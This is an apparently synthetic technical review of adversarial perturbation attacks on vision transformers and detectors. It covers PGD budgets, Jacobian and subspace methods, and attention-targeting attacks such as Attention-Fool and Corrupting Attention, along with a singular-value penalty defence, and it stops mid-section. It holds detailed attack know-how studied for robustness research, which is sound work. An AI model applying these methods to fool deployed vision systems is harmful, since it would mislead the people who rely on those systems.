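# Choosing perturbation directions in adversarial attacks on transformers: low-rank and subspace methods

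## Perturbation directions, budgets and the three meanings of low rank

An adversarial attack on an image model slightly alters an image x by adding a perturbation δ, chosen to make the model give a wrong answer. The altered image x + δ usually looks the same as x to a person. Researchers use these attacks to measure how fragile a model is and to generate training examples that make it more robust. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, δ is a vector with 150,528 entries (224 × 224 × 3 colour channels), and the attacker has to choose its direction as well as its size.

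Attackers who can see inside the model usually take the perturbation direction from the gradient, the vector that lists how fast the model's error grows with each pixel value. Low-rank and subspace methods narrow the choice to far fewer directions. These may come from the model's matrices, from gradients collected beforehand, or from patterns simple enough to store in little memory. The aim may be to save memory, make fewer queries to a model whose internals are hidden, or explain why the model breaks. The term "low rank" can also refer to quite separate properties in different papers.

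### Budgets and the projected gradient step

An attack needs a budget ε, the largest size allowed for δ in a stated norm, because otherwise the attacker could swap the image for another one. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry, so an ℓ∞ budget lets each pixel value change by up to ε, independently of the others.

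Budgets in the two norms are not interchangeable. If all 150,528 values move by 0.002, the ℓ∞ norm is 0.002 and the ℓ2 norm is about 0.78. *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack* (Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco, 2024) uses an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 on ImageNet. Spread evenly over the image, that budget moves each value by only 0.0006.

The standard way to spend a budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the attack as a constrained maximisation: among all perturbations within the budget, find the one with the highest loss L, where the loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. For an ℓ∞ budget, one step is

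x_next = Π( x_now + α · sign(∇ₓL) ).

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, sign replaces each of its entries by +1 or −1, and α is the step size. The projection Π then clips every pixel value that has moved more than ε from the original. The attacker recomputes the gradient at the new image and repeats. A single step with α = ε is an older attack, the fast gradient sign method. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient divided by its length, then shrinks δ back to length ε if it has become longer.

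The two steps differ because the best direction depends on the norm. Close to x the loss is roughly linear, L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ, where g is the gradient at x. Under an ℓ2 budget of ε, the largest possible gain is ε‖g‖₂, and only δ = εg/‖g‖₂ reaches it. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the best choice is δ = ε·sign(g), which gains ε times the sum of the absolute entries of g. For example, if g = (3, −4) and ε = 1, the best ℓ2 perturbation is (0.6, −0.8), which gains 5, while the best ℓ∞ perturbation is (1, −1), which gains 7. The ℓ∞ perturbation has a different direction and a larger ℓ2 norm.

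Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from as many as 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, although the perturbations lay far apart. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their models classified small images (MNIST digits and CIFAR-10) and predate vision transformers, but the method has carried over. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences. Ordinary PGD can move in every input direction, which makes it a full-gradient attack and the baseline for any method that uses only some of those directions.

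### From pixels to tokens

A transformer is a neural network that works on a sequence of vectors, called tokens. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied one to images with few changes. Its vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224 by 224 image gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The same learned matrix E maps every flattened patch to a token, which also has 768 numbers in the "Base" size of the model. The network adds a learned position vector to each token and places another learned vector, the class token, at the front, for a total of 197 tokens.

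The tokens then pass through attention layers that alternate with small networks. Each attention layer updates every token using all the others, with weights that form a 197 by 197 matrix called the attention map. The small networks process each token separately. At the end, a classification layer takes only the class token and outputs one score, called a logit, for each class.

The patch step is linear, so a change δₚ to one patch changes that patch's token by exactly δₚE and leaves the other 196 tokens unchanged. The class token has no pixels of its own, so a perturbation can reach the prediction only through attention. This is one reason for an attacker to look for directions in the attention map.

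### The Jacobian and the loss gradient

Let the model take d input numbers and return C logits, z = f(x). The Jacobian J is the C by d matrix whose entry in row c and column i is the slope of logit c with respect to input i. For a small perturbation, f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ. The loss depends on the pixels only through the logits, so the chain rule gives, for each input i,

∂L/∂xᵢ = Σ_c (∂L/∂z_c)(∂z_c/∂xᵢ),

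and, for all inputs together,

∇ₓL = Jᵀ∇_zL.

The gradient with respect to the pixels is the transposed Jacobian times the gradient with respect to the logits. For a 1,000-class model on a 224 by 224 RGB image, the Jacobian has 1,000 by 150,528 entries, but PGD does not require the full matrix because one backward pass through the network computes the product directly.

The formula also confines the gradient at any one image to a subspace of at most 1,000 dimensions, out of the input's 150,528, because the gradient is a weighted sum of the C rows of J. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) derives the smallest successful perturbation under the same linear approximation. Let m be the correct class's logit minus its nearest rival's, and let w be the rival's row of J minus the correct class's row. The shortest δ that closes the gap is mw/‖w‖₂², which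 has length m/‖w‖₂ and is also a combination of rows of J.

### Singular values, rank and subspaces

A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of a chosen list of directions, and its dimension k is the number of independent directions in the list. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix W as UΣVᵀ. This pairs each input direction vᵢ (a column of V, called a right singular vector) with an output direction uᵢ and a gain σᵢ, called the singular value, such that Wvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ. The vᵢ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the uᵢ. The rank of W is the number of non-zero singular values.

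The matrix A with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) sends (1, 1) to (4, 4) and (1, −1) to (2, −2), so its singular directions are the two diagonals, its singular values are 4 and 2, and its rank is 2. A low-rank approximation keeps only the largest singular values. Keeping the 4 and dropping the 2 gives the matrix whose four entries are all 2, which still sends (1, 1) to (4, 4) but sends (1, −1) to zero. This matrix has rank 1, and an input affects its output only through the input's component in the one-dimensional subspace spanned by (1, 1).

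If A is the Jacobian of a toy model with two pixels and two classes, a push along (1, 1) moves the logits furthest, but it raises both equally and leaves the prediction unchanged. When the logits are equal and the first class is correct, the cross-entropy loss has gradient (−0.5, 0.5) with respect to the logits. Multiplying by Aᵀ gives the gradient with respect to the pixels, (−1, 1). This attack direction has the smaller singular value. Singular values rank directions by how far they move the output, but whether that movement matters depends on the loss. Any method that picks directions by SVD alone has to deal with this.

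### Three properties that share a name

| What has low rank | Highest possible value for a 224 by 224 colour image | What a low value gives |
|---|---|---|
| One perturbation, laid out as an image | 224 in each colour channel | A pattern that few numbers can store |
| A collection of many perturbations | 150,528 dimensions | A search over k coefficients in place of all pixel values |
| A matrix inside the model, such as J | 1,000 for the Jacobian of a 1,000-class model | Few input directions that affect that matrix's output |

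Savostianova and colleagues cap the matrix rank of each colour channel of a single perturbation δ at a chosen r by writing the channel as a tall thin matrix times a short wide one. At rank one, each pixel value is the product of one number for its row and one for its column, so 448 numbers describe a channel that would otherwise need 50,176.

The matrix rank of a perturbation has no bearing on how many directions an attacker needs. If a perturbation brightens the pixels on the main diagonal of the image, each channel is a multiple of the identity matrix and has the full rank of 224. Yet an attacker who uses only this pattern, at any strength, stays within a one-dimensional subspace. Perturbations that change one value in one channel have matrix rank one, the lowest possible, but there are 150,528 of them, and they are linearly independent and span the whole image space. A finding that successful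 perturbations have low matrix rank therefore puts no limit on the dimension of the subspace they span. Rank-one patterns also don't form a subspace, because adding two of them generally gives a pattern of rank two.

Liu and colleagues switch between these meanings. Their proof is about the Jacobian, whose rank is at most C, but their measurements are of the singular values of an image's colour channels. They ran PGD and a second white-box attack (one that sees the whole model) on 1,000 images and recorded how much each singular value changed. On ImageNet, about 70% of the relative changes were close to zero, both for a vision transformer and for two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet. These measurements do not confirm the proof, because a Jacobian of rank 1,000 is compatible with perturbations of any matrix rank.

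The proof covers less than the phrase "inherently low-rank" suggests, for two further reasons. First, it applies to the gradient itself, and the sign step of ℓ∞ PGD generally produces a vector outside the row space of J. Second, it applies to one image at a time. Each image has its own Jacobian, and 151 images whose row spaces did not overlap could together span all 150,528 dimensions. Whether the gradients of many images share a small subspace is an empirical question that has to be settled by collecting and examining those gradients.

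### What confinement to a subspace costs

The most direct use of a subspace V is to confine the search: δ must lie in V. What this costs depends on one number. Let Pg be the projection of the gradient onto V, that is, the part of g that lies inside it. The captured energy is

ρ = ‖Pg‖₂² / ‖g‖₂²,

the share of the gradient's squared length that V contains. It runs from 0, when V is perpendicular to the gradient, to 1, when V contains it.

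Assume a locally linear loss and an ℓ2 budget ε. For any δ in V, g·δ = Pg·δ, because the part of g orthogonal to V contributes nothing. This product is largest when δ points along Pg and uses the whole budget, where it equals ε‖Pg‖₂, or √ρ · ε‖g‖₂ by the definition of ρ. The full-gradient attack gains ε‖g‖₂, so restricting δ to V keeps a fraction √ρ of the full gain. A subspace with a quarter of the gradient's energy therefore keeps half of the gain, and one with 1% keeps a tenth. In the toy model, the subspace of the largest singular value has ρ = 0, so an attack restricted to it gains nothing, while the other diagonal has ρ = 1 and gives the full gain.

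*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves an inverse form of this rule for linear classifiers. To change the class, a perturbation confined to V must be 1/√ρ times as long as the shortest unconfined one. For a random subspace, ρ is close to k/d, so the factor is about √(d/k). If k is 1% of d, the perturbation must be about ten times as long. Along a single random direction in a 224 by 224 RGB image, it must be about 388 times as long, which explains why random noise rarely fools a classifier that a chosen perturbation fools easily.

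Fawzi and colleagues checked the √(d/k) prediction on four trained networks, using 1,000 images for each and random subspaces as small as 1% of the full dimension. The average perturbation length was within 10% of the prediction in every case and within 4% on ImageNet. All four networks were convolutional (two LeNet models, VGG-F and VGG-19), so this check does not cover transformers, though the linear argument does not depend on the architecture.

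Random subspaces are therefore a weak choice, and the task is to find a small subspace with high ρ. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, analyse the obvious candidate. It is spanned by the k directions in which the gradients of many images, each scaled to length one, concentrate most (the leading eigenvectors of their covariance matrix). If the k largest eigenvalues make up a share s of the sum of all the eigenvalues, their theorem limits the fraction of images for which ρ is low. With s = 0.9, at least 87% of the images to which the theorem applies have √ρ of 0.5 or more. The theorem is stated for two-class models and does not determine how large k must be to reach a given share, which depends on the model and the data.

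Although a single gradient gives only one best direction, an image can have dozens of separate adversarial directions if the budget is large enough for weak ones to succeed. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) prove that at most 1/a² mutually perpendicular directions (rounded down, and never more than d) can each keep a fraction a of the full gain, because each captures a² of the energy and the shares cannot add up to more than 1. For example, 25 directions can each keep a fifth of the gain. On a fully connected network trained on MNIST, they found an average of 44 successful perpendicular directions per image, of which about 25 also fooled a second network. Between two convolutional networks, the figures fell to 15 and 2.

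The √ρ rule fails for ℓ∞ budgets, where it can underestimate or overestimate the gain of an attack confined to V. If V consists of the multiples of (1, 1) and g = (1, 0), then ρ is one half and the rule predicts 71% of the unconfined gain, but the perturbation ε(1, 1) achieves the full gain of ε. If V instead consists of the multiples of (1, 0) and g = (1, 1), ρ is again one half, but the confined attack achieves only 50% of the unconfined gain.

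Curvature also limits the rule, because the rule uses the gradient at the original image, while PGD recomputes the gradient as it moves. Mądry and colleagues found adversarial perturbations that pointed partly against the original gradient, and the overall correlation with that gradient weakened as the budget grew. They took this as a sign that the subspace view doesn't capture the full variety of attacks. A value of ρ measured on clean images is therefore best used for predictions at small budgets.

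### Subspaces that guide sampling, and subspaces as targets

A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs and has no gradient to project. The attacker usually estimates one by adding many small random probes to the image, querying the model on each, and averaging the probes with weights that depend on how the output changed. The attacker uses a subspace to guide this sampling, drawing the probes from it rather than from all of pixel space. The final perturbation need not lie in the subspace. Some attacks that use only the predicted label start from a different image that already has the wrong label and work back towards the original, so even their first perturbation is an arbitrary difference between two images.

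*QEBA* (2020) gives a lower bound on the alignment between the estimated and true gradients. (The paper uses ρ for the unsquared ratio, which is √ρ here.) Ignoring a correction for curvature and a constant between 2/π and 1, the bound grows as √ρ · √(B/k), where B is the number of queries. Sampling from the whole space means ρ = 1 and k = d, which gives √(B/d), so the subspace improves the bound by a factor of √(ρd/k). For a random subspace, ρ is about k/d and the factor is 1, so the attacker gains nothing from having fewer dimensions. For a well-chosen subspace with 1% of the dimensions and a quarter of the gradient's energy, the factor is 5. Since the bound grows with the square root of B, reaching the same bound then takes a twenty-fifth of the queries.

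A white-box attacker confined to a subspace with those same numbers would have lost half of the gain, and the only benefit would have been a smaller search. Subspaces help most when gradients are hard to obtain. To find good subspaces in that setting, *Subspace Attack* (2019) compares random directions with gradients taken from other models. It measures how much of the victim's true gradient lies outside each subspace, which is equivalent to the energy that the subspace fails to capture. The victim is a wide residual network, which is convolutional.

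A subspace can also define part of the objective. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, attack transformers that answer questions about images. They apply SVD to selected weight matrices and keep the right singular vectors with the smallest gains, which are the directions each matrix nearly erases. For every token entering each matrix, they compute the share of its squared length that lies in this weak subspace, then average over tokens. This is the captured-energy formula, applied to the model's internal features instead of the loss gradient. The attacker adds this average to the objective and takes ordinary gradient steps on the pixels to increase the sum.

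In this design, only the ℓ∞ budget constrains δ. The subspace lies in feature space, several layers away from the pixels, and the gradient of the new objective may point in any input direction. The √ρ rule therefore does not apply, and δ can move as freely as it does in PGD. The attack also saves no computation, since it needs full access to the model and a backward pass at every step. It improves on PGD only if pushing features into weak directions damages the model's answers more than raising the loss does.

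## Directions taken from the attention map

A transformer computes new attention maps for every image, and a white-box attacker can apply SVD to any of them. If only a few singular values are large, a few patterns across the tokens account for most of what the attention layer can pass on, so the map is an obvious place to look for perturbation directions. The SVD also shows why the map's rank is a poor guide to the model's fragility.

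### The map and its output

Each attention layer runs several heads in parallel. A head takes the n tokens, stacked as the rows of a matrix X, and multiplies them by three learned matrices to get queries Q = XW_Q, keys K = XW_K and values V = XW_V. The attention map is

A = softmax( QKᵀ / √d_h ),

where d_h is the length of one query vector. The entries of QKᵀ/√d_h are the attention logits, which are separate from the class logits at the end of the network. The softmax exponentiates each entry of a row and divides by the row's total, so every row of A contains positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output is AV, and each of its rows is a weighted average of the value vectors. In ViT-Base, n is 197 and each of the 12 heads has a d_h of 64.

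### Evidence that the maps have low rank

The best-known measurements of the rank of attention maps come from language models. In *Linformer*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) applied SVD to the attention maps of RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large, with 512 tokens per input, and averaged the results over 10,000 sentences. In each layer and head, a few singular values dominated, followed by a long tail, and the concentration was stronger in higher layers. The researchers also trained a model that compresses the keys and values from 512 positions to 128. It averaged 91.75 on four language tasks, against 92.25 for RoBERTa-base. This second result shows that a model can learn to work with low-rank maps, but not that ordinary models already have them.

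Linformer's theorem gives less support than its title, "self-attention is low rank", implies. It states that a matrix with rank of order log n can replace the attention matrix A when multiplying a value column, with a relative error of at most ε. The proof uses a rank of 5·log(n)/(ε² − ε³). For the 197 tokens of a vision transformer, that rank is at least about 178, reached at a relative error of two thirds. The theorem also concerns the value vectors that the model already has. Since the value matrix V has only 64 columns in ViT-Base, some matrix of rank 64 or less always reproduces AV exactly, whatever the singular values of A. An attacker's changes to V can lie outside the space those columns span. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), a review of attention approximations, accepts that Linformer works in practice but calls the assumptions behind its theory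 "very restrictive".

*Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) proves that tokens become nearly identical with depth in networks made only of attention layers, under a condition on the weights. Their distance from being identical after each layer is roughly proportional to the cube of that distance before it, so the output approaches a rank-one matrix with identical rows. The proof uses the attention map A. When the tokens are nearly alike, every query produces nearly the same weights, and A approaches 1qᵀ, where 1 is a column of ones and q is a single list of weights shared by all queries. Skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output, prevent this collapse, and the small networks between attention layers slow it down. Real transformers have both, so they counteract the tendency the theorem describes.

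Neither result shows how quickly the singular values fall in a vision transformer with 197 tokens. *Attacking Transformers with Feature Diversity Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) uses a related collapse as an attack objective for such models. It selects layers whose features are relatively diverse and follows gradients that make those features more alike. The attack acts directly on the features and does not take its directions from A.

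### How an SVD would select token patterns

The derivation that follows is an illustration of the idea, not a published attack. Hold A fixed and change the value vectors by ΔV, a matrix with one row per token. The output then changes by AΔV. Writing the map as A = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ gives

AΔV = Σ σᵢ uᵢ (vᵢᵀΔV).

Each right singular vector vᵢ has n entries, which assign one weight to each image token. For a given total length of ΔV, the output changes most when ΔV = v₁cᵀ, where c is any vector of feature changes. Every token's value vector then changes along c, scaled by the token's entry in v₁. The SVD leaves c free, so c has to be chosen using the loss, as the direction was in the toy Jacobian example. Keeping the top k singular vectors reduces the space of value changes in one head of ViT-Base from 197 × 64 = 12,608 dimensions to k × 64.

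The attacker must still turn a token pattern into pixels. Let D be the matrix whose rows hold the pixel changes of the 196 patches, and let E be the patch-embedding matrix. In the first layer, ignoring the normalisation that the model applies to each token before attention, the values of the patch tokens change by ΔV = DEW_V. The class token has no pixels, so the attacker removes its column from A before computing the SVD. Let p be the unit-length pattern of 768 pixel values that EW_V amplifies most, with gain τ. The perturbation D = v₁pᵀ then has length 1 and moves the output by σ₁τ, the most possible for a perturbation of that length. It repeats the same small pattern in every patch of the image, at varying strength.

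Deeper in the network, the values depend on the pixels through all the earlier layers. The attacker can pick a target v₁cᵀ and multiply it by the transposed Jacobian of the values with respect to the pixels. This gives the pixel direction that moves the values towards the target fastest. That direction may not give the largest change in AV, because the Jacobian can amplify some token patterns more than others.

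### Two maps of rank one

If all queries in an attention map share the same weights q, the map can be written as A = 1qᵀ, so it has rank one. Its only non-zero singular value is √n·‖q‖₂, and the corresponding right singular vector points along q.

If the weights are uniform, every entry of q is 1/n, the singular value is 1, and the most effective direction shifts all tokens equally. If every query instead attends only to the same token, q has a single entry of 1 and the singular value is √n, which is about 14 for 197 tokens. The most effective direction then changes only that token, and the change appears in full in all n outputs.

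These two maps have the smallest and largest top singular values an attention map can have. The value is never below 1, because shifting all the values alike shifts all the outputs by the same amount, and never above √n, because none of the n rows is longer than 1. The identity map, in which each token places all its weight on itself, has full rank but the same top singular value as the uniform map, 1. Rank alone therefore does not measure vulnerability, and with 197 tokens, even two rank-one maps can differ in top singular value by a factor of 14.

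Even the gain depends on the norm. The factor √n arises because the calculation limits the total ℓ2 length of ΔV, so spreading a change over many tokens makes it smaller at each one. If each token's values can instead move by up to s independently of the others, as an ℓ∞ pixel budget roughly allows, no output can move by more than s, because each output is a weighted average. Shifting all tokens by s in the same direction reaches that limit for every attention map, so the SVD of A gives no useful ranking. The SVD is more informative about attacks that concentrate a large change in a small part of the image, such as adversarial patches, which are visible squares that replace a few tokens' worth of pixels.

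A brief search found no published attack that takes its perturbation directions straight from a decomposed attention map. The closest method is *Patch-Fool* (2022), which uses the map to decide where to place a patch. It sums each column of A over all queries and heads and selects the token with the largest total. For a single head, these sums are one step of power iteration towards v₁, the first right singular vector of A. Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by AᵀA. If that vector is all ones, A leaves it unchanged because the rows of A sum to 1, and Aᵀ turns it into the column sums. If the map has rank one, the sums are exactly proportional to v₁. Patch-Fool uses them only to choose the location, and finds the pixel values by gradient steps on the classification loss and a second loss that draws attention to the patch.

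### What the fixed map leaves out

Changing the pixels also changes the queries and keys, and with them A. To first order, the full change in a head's output is

AΔV + (ΔA)V,

and the derivation above omits the second term. That term passes through the softmax. For one row of weights a with logits z, the derivative is

∂aᵢ/∂zⱼ = aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) if i = j, and −aᵢaⱼ otherwise,

or diag(a) − aaᵀ as a matrix. Every entry is zero when one weight equals 1 and the rest equal 0, a state known as saturation. With two tokens weighted 0.5 each, the derivative of a weight with respect to its own logit is 0.25. At 0.99 and 0.01 it is 0.0099, and at 0.9999 and 0.0001 it is 0.0001. The term (ΔA)V also vanishes if all logits in a row rise equally, since the weights then stay the same, or if all the value vectors are identical.

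Large changes to the logits can still alter the attention map when the derivative is close to zero. In the last of those examples, the two logits differ by 9.21. Raising the smaller one by 10 increases its weight from 0.0001 to 0.69, whereas the derivative predicts a weight of about 0.001. An attacker who follows the gradient therefore has almost no reason to start in that direction.

In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) split the gradient of each head's output into a part that flows through the attention weights and a part that flows through the values. In the first six layers of five ViT and DeiT classifiers (DeiT is a vision transformer with a different training recipe), the median ratio of the first part to the second was between 0.027 and 0.066, so the attention part was typically about 20 times smaller. These figures come from a single natural image and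 are only a rough guide. They suggest that ordinary PGD follows roughly the gradient it would if the attention weights A were held fixed, and that PGD on the classification loss largely misses what altering A could achieve.

### Drawing all attention to one token

Lovisotto and colleagues exploited the neglected term by writing an objective directly on the attention logits. Their attack, Attention-Fool, places a patch over one token and raises the average logit of that token's key across all queries. It combines these averages across heads and layers with a smooth maximum, which lets the attack concentrate on the heads and layers that respond most, and adds the result to the usual classification loss. One variant raises only the logit from the class token's query. When the attack succeeds, A moves towards the single-token map, where a change to the patch's value vector affects every output.

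The test used 1,000 ImageNet images with a 16 by 16 patch in the top left corner, which covers 0.5% of a 224 by 224 image. The patch could take any pixel values. After 250 steps of PGD on the classification loss alone, ViT-Base still classified 13.5% of the patched images correctly. The all-query attention objective reduced this to 5.0%, and the class-token variant reduced it to 2.6%. Stronger PGD with momentum, which averages gradients over steps, reduced accuracy to 3.1% by itself and to 0.1% with either attention objective. The attention objectives helped less, and less reliably, on DeiT-Base. With momentum, the all-query objective raised accuracy from 16.8% to 19.3%, while the class-token variant lowered it to 13.1%.

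The comparison with *Patch-Fool* suggests that the softmax weakens the attack. Patch-Fool's attention loss uses the attention weights after the softmax. With the patch location and optimiser matched, it left ViT-Base at 17.5% accuracy, a weaker result than the classification loss with momentum would have given.

In a separate simulation, Lovisotto and colleagues drew random token vectors and measured how far one had to move before at least 95% of queries gave it an attention weight of 0.99 or more. The required distance was smaller when the query and key matrices had a larger scale, when the vectors had more dimensions, and when the average token was further from zero. Trained models appear to be vulnerable, since the largest singular value of W_QW_Kᵀ in the first layer was 60.96 for trained ViT-Base and 175.28 for DeiT-Base, against 0.80 at random initialisation. Unlike the singular values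 of A, these depend only on the model's weights, so they are the same for all images.

### Attacking attention without a patch

An attack can also disturb attention with a small perturbation spread over the whole image. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) uses two losses. The first multiplies the clean and perturbed attention maps of the last layer entry by entry and sums the products, using the maps after the softmax and leaving out the class token's row and column. Minimising this sum moves weight away from the tokens that had most of it. The second loss moves the image's final embedding away from its clean value. Its printed formula would do the opposite if minimised, so the paper's description of the loss is probably closer to what was run. Neither loss needs a label or a caption, so the same perturbation can be used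 against many tasks.

With an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, the attention loss alone succeeded against a ViT-B/16 classifier on 86.4% of test images. The embedding loss reached 97.9%, both together 98.4%, and PGD with access to the labels 99.9%. On tasks that depend on the layout of the image, the attention loss did more damage than the embedding loss. One test used BLIP-2, a captioning model with a transformer image encoder, and measured CIDEr, a score that compares captions with human ones. At a budget of 8/255, the attention loss lowered CIDEr on COCO images from 1.29 to 0.08, while the embedding loss lowered it to 0.19. For a segmentation model built on DINOv2 ViT-B/14, the average overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 0.450 to 0.010 under the attention loss and to 0.044 under the embedding loss.

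Silva and colleagues attribute this pattern to the greater importance of relations between tokens in fine-grained tasks. The choice of loss may also contribute. The attention loss includes only the last layer's weights between patch tokens. Segmentation uses the patch tokens directly, but in a classifier that uses only the class token, these weights cannot influence the prediction. The loss's success on classification must therefore come from side effects on earlier layers or on the class token.

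These attacks put attention into the objective, unlike methods such as *TESSER* (2025), which regularises gradients in a transformer's modules so that perturbations transfer better to other models. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) introduces AFOG, short for Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient. Its "attention map" is a set of learned weights, one per pixel, that strengthen or weaken the perturbation in different parts of the image. The attack optimises those weights together with the perturbation to disrupt the detector's boxes and class labels. Despite its name, it does not use the model's own attention, A. Adding the weights improved the attack by 15.1% on average.

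AFOG's main targets are detection transformers, which locate objects as well as naming them. DETR-R50, the smallest of them, passes an image through a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and then through a transformer. Mean average precision (mAP) scores detectors from 0 to 100. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 and ten steps, AFOG reduced DETR-R50 from 42.1 to 4.1 mAP, and a detector with a Swin-L transformer backbone from 56.8 to 7.3. Yahn and colleagues also found that DETR's attention lost its association with the objects as the attack progressed, but kept it in examples where the attack failed.

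### Corrupting the attention logits of detectors

Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, make that breakdown the aim of the attack. They run the detector once on the clean image and find the tokens inside its predicted boxes. For each of these tokens and every head in the last encoder layer, they replace the row of attention logits with a corrupted target. PGD then changes the pixels to reduce the squared difference between the actual and target logits. The objective contains no detection loss. The attack uses the same ℓ∞ budget (8/255) and number of steps (ten) as AFOG.

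| Target | Change to each row of logits | DETR-R50 mAP | DINO-Swin-L mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | None | 42.1 | 56.8 |
| Random perturbation | No target | 39.9 | 56.2 |
| Dispersion | All logits become equal | 0.97 | 4.73 |
| Re-ranking | The order of the logits reverses | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Peak-suppression | The least-attended key receives the peak and the rest become flat | 2.48 | 1.59 |
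| Permutation | The logits move to randomly chosen keys | 2.58 | 9.22 |

The DINO detectors are unrelated to the DINOv2 model above. Their encoder uses deformable attention, in which each query takes features from a few sampled positions instead of weighing all tokens. The attack applies the same targets to this smaller set of weights.

The results also support the point about rank, because attacks can do damage by moving the top singular value of A in either direction. Dispersion moves the object rows towards uniform attention, which has the lowest possible top singular value, and it is the most damaging target on DETR-R50. Attention-Fool does harm by moving the map towards the highest possible value. Applying the same permutation to every row would put the weights on the wrong tokens without changing any of the singular values. The change in A ruins detection, and the fixed-map derivation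 omits this term.

The decision to target logits follows from the softmax derivative. When Jayasundara and colleagues applied the dispersion target to the weights after the softmax, DETR-R50 kept 7.96 mAP, compared with 0.97 when they targeted logits. With re-ranking, it kept 7.45 compared with 1.28. This is probably because the softmax shrinks gradients unevenly. Saturated rows contribute almost nothing to the combined gradient, so the step direction mainly reflects the rows that are still easy to move. Small gradients alone would not explain the difference, since PGD's sign step ignores their overall size.

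The paper presents the attack as the new state of the art, but the evidence is stronger for some detectors than for others. Its comparison with AFOG uses figures from the earlier paper and covers only AFOG's general version. With dispersion, the new attack beats that version on seven of eight detectors and narrowly loses on the one with a ConvNeXt backbone, where it leaves an mAP of 3.98 against AFOG's 3.9. Yahn and colleagues also reported a variant of AFOG that tries to make all detections vanish. This variant leaves lower mAP than dispersion on all six DINO-based detectors, for example 2.4 against 4.73 on Swin-L and 4.1 against 11.56 on EVA, the largest model. Re-ranking does better than the variant on Swin-L, at 1.44. On the two DETR models, the new attack is clearly ahead of every AFOG variant. Attention is therefore an effective target on both DETR and DINO-based detectors, but a well-chosen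 detection loss can be at least as strong on the DINO-based ones, which use deformable attention.

These attention attacks all take full-gradient steps on the pixels and use attention only to define the objective.

### A singular-value penalty as a defence

Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SpecFormer*, use singular values to defend vision transformers. They penalise the weight matrices instead of A, adding to the training loss

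λ·[ σ²max(W_Q) + σ²max(W_K) + σ²max(W_V) ]

for each head and layer, where σmax is the largest singular value and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A full SVD at every training step would be slow, so they estimate each σmax with one step of power iteration.

The justification is a bound on how much an attention layer's output can change per unit of change in its input X, within a radius r of a given input X₀:

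n(n + 1)·(‖X₀‖ + r)²·[ ‖W_V‖‖W_Q‖‖W_K‖ + ‖W_V‖ ].

Here ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W, and ‖X₀‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of X₀. The two terms in the bracket resemble those in the product rule. The term with all three matrices reflects changes in the attention weights, and the term with W_V alone reflects changes in the values. Reducing the norms of the weight matrices lowers both terms. The bound is far too loose to guarantee anything about a particular image, since n(n + 1) is already 39,006 for 197 tokens, but it indicates which quantities to reduce.

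The penalty's measured benefits are uneven. On ImageNet with standard training, it raised ViT-Base's accuracy under a two-step PGD attack from 10.79% to 11.59%, and its accuracy on clean images from 79.11% to 80.04%. With adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked images, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 32.58% to 32.82%. On CIFAR-10, which has smaller images, ViT-Base with standard training improved from 31.88% to 52.91% under two-step PGD, but only from 9.12% to 10.39% under AutoAttack, a stronger suite of attacks. Most of the apparent gain therefore reflects the weakness of the two-step test. On CIFAR-100 with adversarial training, the penalty lowered ViT-Base's AutoAttack accuracy from 26.14% to 22.80%. Training with the penalty took 1.5 times as long as for an ordinary ViT, or 2.5 times with adversarial training.

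The penalty addresses one of the conditions that Lovisotto and colleagues identified, the large scale of the query and key matrices. Smaller matrices tend to produce smaller logits and flatter attention, which makes it harder for one token to capture all queries. But flatter attention is also less saturated, so more of the gradient can pass through the softmax and guide an attacker. Hu and colleagues tested general-purpose attacks (FGSM, PGD, CW and AutoAttack), so their results do not establish which effect would be stronger against an attack that targets the attention logits. Two years later, Jayasundara and colleagues listed defences for encoder attention as future work.

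## Directions taken from the singular vectors of the Jacobian

The Jacobian J describes how the logits respond to small changes in the pixels, including through the attention weights, whereas an attention map describes only one step inside the transformer. The right singular vectors of J are directions in pixel space, so an attacker can add them to an image without first converting a token pattern into pixels. Unlike the singular vectors of a weight matrix, they change with every image.

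### The direction that moves the outputs most

Write the perturbation as a combination of the right singular vectors, δ = Σ cᵢvᵢ. J turns each vᵢ into σᵢuᵢ, and the uᵢ are perpendicular and have length 1, so

‖Jδ‖₂² = Σ σᵢ²cᵢ².

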